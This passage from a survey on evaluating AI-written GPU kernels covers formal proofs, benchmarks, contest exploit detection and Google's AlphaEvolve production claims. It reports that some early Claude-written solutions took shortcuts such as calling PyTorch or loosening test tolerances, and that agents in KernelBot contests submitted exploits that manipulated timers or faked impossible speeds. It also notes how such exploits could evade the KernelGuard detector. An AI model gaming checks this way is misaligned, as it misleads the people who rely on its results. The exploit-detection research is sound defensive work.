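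Martínez and Sorensen used Claude models to write Kuiper kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. For each task, an agent wrote a kernel and ran the benchmark's test. It then wrote the specification and the proof, using the checker's error messages to find the steps that still needed work. Some early solutions called PyTorch instead of doing the calculation themselves or used tests with looser tolerances. The researchers banned both and reviewed every solution before accepting it.

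Rounding makes it impossible to prove that most kernels give exactly the right real number. Kuiper instead uses a relation, written ≈, between a floating-point number and the real number it stands for. If f ≈ x and g ≈ y, then f + g ≈ x + y, where the first sum is rounded and the second is exact. If h ≈ z as well, then (f + g) + h and f + (g + h) are both ≈ x + y + z, so the relation holds for either order of addition.

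About four-fifths of the 100 proofs use this relation. These proofs show that a kernel follows the right formula, but they don't limit its rounding error. The matrix kernel that differed from PyTorch by 53.5 and its more accurate replacement both satisfy the same specification. For simpler operations, such as ReLU or finding a maximum, the proofs specify the exact floating-point output.

The proofs also depend on the proof checker, the translation into CUDA, NVIDIA's compiler and the chip all working correctly. Martínez and Sorensen left a few technical steps unproved, and small pieces of unverified code connect the kernels to the benchmark. CUDA has no official mathematical description, so Kuiper's developers based their model of a GPU on their reading of the documentation. Kuiper also does not rule out kernels that wait forever.

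As in Lean, a proof is useful only if the statement it proves is the right one. If a softmax specification required only that each row add up to 1, a kernel could satisfy it by returning 1/n everywhere, where n is the row length. To catch such gaps, Martínez and Sorensen had a person review the specifications.

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) instead proves properties of CUDA code after a model has written it. According to Martínez and Sorensen, the system proved that 74% of the single-operation kernels were free of memory errors and races, but it proved functional correctness for only 14%.

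### The cost in speed

Martínez and Sorensen say their 100 kernels are not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA, though they give no speedup figures. The proofs add nothing to the running time, because the translation into CUDA leaves them out. Martínez and colleagues also wrote optimized matrix kernels in Kuiper that are about as fast as handwritten code and competitive with NVIDIA's cuBLAS library.

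Proving a fast program correct is hard work. *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026) points out that a Kuiper proof must cover the final code, including everything the programmer did to make it fast.

Vedadi Gargary and colleagues reduce this work by combining proofs with tests. An agent rewrites the fast kernel and the reference into much simpler programs that do as little work in parallel as possible. Each simple program's output must match its original's bit for bit on every test input. Agents then translate the simple programs into Kuiper, test that the translations' outputs match too, and prove that the two translations compute the same formula.

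The researchers started with 100 kernels written by GPT-5.6 Sol that had all passed KernelBench's standard test. Two did nothing. Fifteen matched PyTorch exactly on every input and needed no proof. The researchers took 14 of the others through the full process and completed proofs for 11. Two of the remaining three used features that Kuiper did not support. The third replaced an exponential with a polynomial approximation, which may be accurate enough in practice but is a different formula.

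The full process took a median of about 2.4 hours and 5.7 million tokens per kernel. It also worked on a merged kernel up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch, so the process can be used with fast code. However, the proof applies only to the simple program, and only tests check that the fast kernel matches it, so a rare fault in the fast kernel could go undetected.

### Errors that each check can miss

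The table compares KernelBench's fixed test, held-out tests and a complete Kuiper proof with a sound specification.

| Error | Fixed sample test | Held-out tests | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs wrong by less than the tolerance | Misses it | Catch it if some inputs give larger outputs | Catches it if the formula is wrong |
| Failure at an unusual input size | Misses it | Catch it if they include such a size | Catches it if the proof covers that size |
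| Wrong answer for a few specific input values | Usually misses it | Usually miss it | Catches it |
| Race that rarely affects the output | Usually misses it | Usually miss it | Catches it |
| Large rounding error in a correct formula | Catches it if the sample triggers it | Catch it if their inputs trigger it | Usually misses it |
| Kernel that never finishes | Catches it if it happens during the test | Catch it if it happens during a test | Misses it |
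| Compiler or chip fault | Catches it if it affects the sample | Catch it if it affects their inputs | Misses it |

Proofs and tests can therefore complement each other. In the task with sums of a million products, the inaccurate kernel met the specification but failed KernelBench's test, which led the researchers to use Kahan summation. They tried to reproduce the failure on a similar task with shorter sums, but the random inputs did not trigger it.

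## Evidence from competitions, working software and company reports

Laboratory tests usually examine a kernel by itself, on tasks that researchers chose. Open contests expose an evaluator to thousands of attempts by people and agents who want to win, and tests in working software show whether a faster part speeds up the whole program. Companies that use evolved code report gains from daily operation, though outsiders can rarely check these reports.

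### False submissions in open contests

KernelBot is an online platform for contests in writing fast GPU programs, called kernels. Its evaluation code is public, so contestants can read how it checks and times a kernel. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (2026), Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues found several ways to get false results past these checks. Some exploits manipulated the timer, and some produced scores that no chip could physically achieve.

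The researchers therefore added KernelGuard, which combines three kinds of check:

- Fixed rules, which experts wrote at first, look for known tricks in the code.
- A speed check flags running times that are physically impossible. The limit is deliberately cautious, so that honest kernels pass.
- A language model with access to tools looks for tricks that the rules miss. KernelGuard turns the model's most confident findings into new fixed rules, which are cheap to run and which people can read.

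Three AMD contests received 182,798 submissions over 32 days. Before KernelGuard went into use, the researchers counted 4,889 of 141,800 submissions as exploits, or 3.45%. Afterwards, they counted 152 of 40,998, or 0.37%. Both people and coding agents took part, so neither percentage measures the error rate of evolutionary search.

### Detected exploits and actual exploits

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 submissions exploit the evaluator, both before and after a change in the checks. If the organizers catch 35 of them before the change, the detected rate is 3.5%. If contestants then learn to avoid the checks and the organizers catch only 4, the detected rate falls to 0.4%, although just as many submissions exploit the evaluator.

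The fall in the AMD contests could also be real, since contestants may stop submitting exploits after seeing them rejected. The published totals cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because no comparable contest ran without KernelGuard at the same time and contestants may behave differently late in a contest.

The rule-based part is publicly available as the PyPI package *KernelGuard*, which can classify a single submission. A contestant could realistically revise an exploit until the package no longer flags it, although the speed check and the language model might still catch it.

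Auditing a random sample of accepted submissions by hand would give a better estimate. If auditors found 5 exploits in a sample of 500, about 1% of accepted submissions would be false, nearly three times the detected rate of 0.37%. Outsiders could do this because the organizers release all submissions after each contest, according to *KernelBot*, the paper that introduced the platform. Hugging Face's *KernelBot Competition Data* includes submissions written for AMD's MI300 chip.

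Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of submissions, while *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* reports that 39.5% of 2,638 kernels accepted by another system were broken. The two rates cannot be used to rank the systems by honesty, because a broken kernel need not be an exploit and the kernels came from different sources.

Careful auditing is slow. A programmer who runs an independent kernel benchmark alone, outside a full-time job, applied on Manifund for $15,000 to cover six months. A third of that would pay for the programmer's time, most of which goes into audits. The benchmark publishes the full record of every run and lists a result only after an audit. The programmer reports that audits have disqualified several impressive results, but gives no total, so the disqualification rate cannot be calculated.

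### The arithmetic of partial speedups

Making a kernel faster can save at most the kernel's share of the program's running time. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and one kernel accounts for 10 of them. Doubling the kernel's speed cuts its time to 5 seconds and the program's to 95, a saving of 5%. Even if the kernel took no time, the saving would be only 10%.

In general, if a kernel takes a share p of the running time and its speedup is s, the program saves

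p × (1 − 1/s)

of its original time. This is a form of Amdahl's law.

| Kernel's share of running time | Saved with a speedup of 1.25 | Saved with a speedup of 2 | Saved with a speedup of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 45% |

A modest speedup of a kernel that takes half of a program's running time saves more time overall than a tenfold speedup of one that takes 2%. Announcements that give only the kernel's speedup omit its share of the running time, which readers need to work out the overall gain.

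The formula also assumes that the kernel's time adds to everything else. If the GPU runs the kernel while waiting for data from another machine, and the data arrive after the kernel finishes, a faster kernel saves no time. A replacement kernel can also add work, for instance if the program has to rearrange its data before calling it.

Some contests now cover complete systems as well as kernels. AMD's *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* (2026) offered $1.1 million in prizes for work on kernels and on the overall speed at which AMD's chips run language models.

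### Replacing a kernel in a live engine

A serving engine is the software that receives users' requests and runs a language model to answer them. In *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), Xing, Zhai and colleagues built a way to replace kernels in such an engine without changing its code. When the engine calls an operation, a dispatcher looks up the fastest validated kernel for inputs of that kind. If there is none, the dispatcher uses the original kernel.

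The tasks also come from real use. The researchers ran several language models in the serving engine SGLang, fed them prompts from a collection of conversations, and recorded the inputs that reached each kernel. This produced 79 kernel tasks with 2,474 sets of inputs. Agents using models from 2025 then wrote kernels and refined them with feedback from the benchmark. The baseline for most operations was FlashInfer, a library optimized by experts.

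The best agent-written kernels ran up to 3.7 times as fast as FlashInfer on a normalization step and up to 6.1 times as fast on one form of attention. On three more complicated operations, the best kernels ran at only 0.16 to 0.53 times FlashInfer's speed. The largest speedup, 116-fold on a matrix product, came from calling NVIDIA's cuBLAS library and comparing it with a plain PyTorch reference.

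For the test in a live engine, Xing and colleagues chose a normalization kernel and used SGLang to serve an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Routing the original FlashInfer kernel through the dispatcher added less than 0.8% to the time per request. They then tried two agent-written kernels.

| Kernel | One run alone, batch of 1 (ms) | Whole request, batch of 1 (ms) | One run alone, batch of 64 (ms) | Whole request, batch of 64 (ms) |
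|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 0.0110 | 463 | 0.0112 | 934 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0120 | 483 | 0.0160 | 939 |
| Written by GPT-5 | 0.0270 | 594 | 0.0247 | 1,055 |

Xing and colleagues show that slower kernels lead to slower responses for users. Both agent-written kernels in their experiment were slower than the one they replaced, so the results do not directly demonstrate their conclusion that kernel gains lead to faster responses, though a real gain probably would.

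Timing the kernels alone predicted the order of the results but not the size of the differences. With a batch of 64, GPT-5's kernel took 0.0135 milliseconds longer per run than FlashInfer and Gemini's took 0.0048 milliseconds longer, so GPT-5's slowdown was about three times as large. But GPT-5's kernel delayed the whole request by 121 milliseconds, about 24 times as much as the 5 milliseconds for Gemini's. Each request time is an average over only four requests, so noise may explain part of the discrepancy. Measuring the complete system is still the only reliable way to learn how much a kernel changes its speed.

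### Tasks from accepted code changes

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a second benchmark, *RealisticTritonBench*, to test whether models can do the real work of kernel developers. They reviewed about 2,000 proposed changes to PyTorch, SGLang and another serving engine, vLLM, and selected 31 that the projects had accepted and that involved Triton, a Python-based language for writing kernels. For each change, an agent received a description and the relevant code, and had to write the kernel.

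The researchers put each new kernel into the original software and ran three kinds of test. Unit tests checked the kernel's outputs. A standard benchmark checked whether the kernel made the language model less accurate. An external program then measured how long users would wait for the first token of an answer and for each later one. To succeed, a kernel had to do as well as the developers' own version on the unit tests, cause no loss of accuracy, and keep both speeds at 98% or more of that version's.

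| Task | Number of tasks | Passed all unit tests | Succeeded overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an existing kernel faster | 13 | 56.9% | 23.1% |
| Fix or extend an existing kernel | 7 | 54.3% | 31.4% |
| Write a new kernel | 11 | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| All tasks | 31 | 43.2% | 18.7% |

These are averages over five models and settings, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The overall success rate was less than half the unit-test pass rate, because many kernels that passed made the language model less accurate or the software slower.

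One such kernel was part of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its layers' components. The developers' version computed a long sum in order. The agent's version split the sum among threads that added their parts in whatever order they finished, and also rounded the results differently. The resulting errors were tiny, and the kernel passed all its unit tests. But the errors built up over dozens of layers and thousands of generated tokens until the model did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

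Huang and colleagues point out that no fixed tolerance for a single kernel can reliably prevent this. The same error may be harmless in a model that uses the kernel once and damaging in one that uses it in every layer. Testing the whole system also makes several exploits useless. The external program keeps timing until the answer arrives, so the measured time includes work that a kernel has hidden from an ordinary GPU timer.

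Kernels that passed all their unit tests were, on average, 1.06 times as fast as the developers' versions for the first token and 0.96 times as fast for later ones. The first figure depends heavily on GPT-5.4, whose few correct kernels averaged 1.375. The other four models averaged 0.98.

An average near 1 is fairly good, because the baseline was code that experienced developers had reviewed and accepted. The experiment did not use evolutionary search. A search that used the whole system's speed and accuracy as its fitness score might do better, although each evaluation would take far longer than running one kernel.

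### Google's figures for its own systems

Google has the complete systems that outside researchers have to imitate. Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 and reported gains in data-centre scheduling, AI training and chip design.

| Reported result | Baseline | Who checked it | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% of worldwide computing resources recovered | Google's earlier scheduling rule | Google, in simulation and after deployment | The new rule, but not the job records |
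| Matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster | Rule written by Google's experts | Google, on input sizes the search had not used | The reported average |
| Gemini training time 1% shorter | Training without the new rule | Google | The reported figure |
| FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster | Code that a compiler had already optimized | Google, with random inputs and expert review | The reported figure |
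| Simpler arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | Google's earlier circuit design | Google's chip designers | A description of the change |

The scheduling result concerns Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A job needs both processors and memory. If the jobs on a machine fill its memory but use only half its processors, the other half sits idle. AlphaEvolve's rule scores the machines available for each job, much as FunSearch's packing rules score bins, and the scores are meant to avoid this idle capacity. Recovering 0.7% of capacity is like gaining seven machines for every thousand.

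Novikov and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule had been in use for more than a year. The AlphaEvolve paper prints the rule, which is only a few lines long, so anyone can read how it works. But how well a packing rule works depends on the items that arrive. Herrmann and Pallez could beat FunSearch's rules with a two-number rule because the item distributions were public. Without the job records behind the 0.7% figure, nobody outside Google can check whether an equally simple alternative to AlphaEvolve's rule would have done as well.

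The two Gemini figures appear consistent with each other. A speedup of 1.23 cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%, which would shorten training by 1% if the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time. That share is plausible for an important matrix operation, but Google has not published the real one. It has also not said whether engineers measured the 1% by comparing training runs or calculated it from the kernel's share.

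The 1% figure is still more informative than the 23% because it covers the complete job. A reader who saw only the 23% could greatly overestimate the effect on Gemini.

The gain on FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, is less closely connected to daily use. The reported "up to" 32.5% is a best case, and Novikov and colleagues described the savings in computing and energy as still to come. The expert review makes it likely that the code is correct, but the announcement contains no figure for a complete model.

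There is good evidence that AlphaEvolve's change to a chip circuit was correct, but only weak evidence that it brought a gain. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit used in matrix multiplication, and Google required verification that the new version still did the same job. Google planned to include it in a future TPU. In the AlphaEvolve paper, Novikov and colleagues gave no figure for the space, power or time saved, and they reported that software used later in the design process had independently found the same simplification. The finished chip might therefore have had it anyway, although finding it earlier can still help the designers.

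### The 2026 impact report

A year later, Novikov and colleagues published a much longer list of uses. It includes uses by several companies outside Google, but the companies' own statements are less specific than the figures beside them.

| Company | Gain reported by Google | Company's own statement in the report |
|---|---|---|
| PacBio, DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | "Meaningfully higher accuracy", without a figure |
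| Schrödinger, drug and materials research | About 4 times faster training and use of molecular models | Screening in "days rather than months" |
| Klarna, payments | Twice the training speed for one large model, with better quality | None |
| FM Logistic, warehousing | 10.4% better routes, saving over 15,000 km a year | None |
| WPP, advertising | 10% higher accuracy than its manual improvements | None |
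| Substrate, chip manufacturing | A severalfold faster simulation | None |

PacBio's statement is useful evidence because it comes from a named senior director at a company whose customers would notice if its machines became less accurate. It supports the claim that errors fell, but not the 30% figure. The 30% is also relative, and the report does not give the number of errors before or after.

Schrödinger's statement about turning months into days does not fit its reported fourfold speedup very well. That speedup would cut a 60-day calculation to 15 days. The company may have meant only a rough comparison, or it may have changed other parts of its process too.

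FM Logistic's figures are easier to reconcile. If the 10.4% is a reduction in distance, saving 15,000 km a year implies a previous total of about 144,000 km, or roughly 400 km a day, which is plausible for a large warehouse operation. Outsiders can check only the arithmetic, because the company's routes and earlier program are not public.

The baseline also matters for the research results. Novikov and colleagues write that a neural network found workable solutions to 14% of electricity-grid problems before AlphaEvolve improved it, and to over 88% afterwards. This is a large improvement, but the figures do not compare the network with the established programs that grid operators use. A workable solution also need not be the cheapest one.

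Google reports more gains in its own software. AlphaEvolve reduced the extra data that the Spanner database writes for each request by 20% and helped reduce software's storage use by nearly 9%. It took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, where earlier work had taken people months. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, says AlphaEvolve proposed a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit, which Google built into its next TPUs. Dean gives no measurement, and the circuit may be the one announced in 2025.

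Readers can check the mathematical results in the report without access to a company's systems. Novikov and colleagues mention better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which concern patterns that every sufficiently large network must contain. An explicit network that avoids these patterns proves such a bound, just as an explicit cap set proves a lower bound on the size of the largest cap set.

### How much production use proves

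Companies have strong reasons to test code before they rely on it, because a bad scheduling rule would waste expensive machines and a faulty kernel could spoil a training run. After deployment, the code also has to handle far more varied inputs than any benchmark contains, and these inputs could not have been available during the search. A rule that has run in Google's data centres for over a year has therefore passed a held-out test that no outside group could match, which is strong evidence that it works and does no obvious harm.

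Continued use is much weaker evidence for the size of the gain. Google would have little reason to remove a rule that recovered 0.2% of its computing instead of 0.7%. Demand for computing changes daily, so simply comparing the months before and after the change could easily mislead. Engineers could get a reliable figure by running the old and new rules on similar groups of machines at the same time. Google may have done so, but it has published only the average, with no range or description of such a comparison.

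Selective reporting is another problem. Novikov and colleagues list successes but not how many other internal projects failed, an omission Davis also criticized in the mathematical results. Google now sells AlphaEvolve, so these reports also serve as advertising. This gives the company less reason to publish disappointing figures, though it doesn't make the published ones false.

Production use is the weakest evidence that evolutionary search itself caused an improvement. Google reports that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. This is a practical advantage even if experts could have found the same code. But Google has not published a comparison with engineers or a simpler search given the same computing budget and evaluator.

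It is reasonable, then, to believe that AlphaEvolve has produced useful code for Google, and to treat 0.7% and 1% as the company's estimates.

### Results from outside users

*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced in December 2025 that Google was offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers at first. Any outsider has been able to run the system since its general release in July 2026, but most of the outside results that Google has publicized are short statements by customers.

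Coolblue, an online retailer, gave one of the more detailed statements. Google Cloud quotes Cas Ruger, a data scientist there, who says that 200 rounds of search reduced the error of the company's sales forecasts by over 5%. The error is the sum of the differences between forecast and actual sales, as a share of total sales. If the 5% is relative, an error of 20% would have fallen to about 19%.

Ruger also describes the evaluator, which combined forecasts for the next 7 days with forecasts for 28 days and penalized forecasts that were too low, since these leave a shop without stock. The winning program used better input data and a mixture of several standard forecasting models. These details do not show whether the 5% improvement was measured on weeks that the search had not used. If it was not, part of the improvement could be luck.

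IT Brief New Zealand printed Ruger's statement in the same words, along with FM Logistic's figure of 10.4%. Both articles repeat what the customers reported, so they count as one piece of evidence for each result and do not independently verify it.

Public kernel benchmarks would allow a more direct comparison. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) includes a table of kernel-writing systems as of 9 November 2026. Several systems have results on KernelBench or SOL-ExecBench, but the table lists AlphaEvolve's tests only as "internal and mathematical" and gives no information about its safeguards against exploits. A customer could run AlphaEvolve on one of these benchmarks with the same budget as an open system, but would also have to publish the evaluator.
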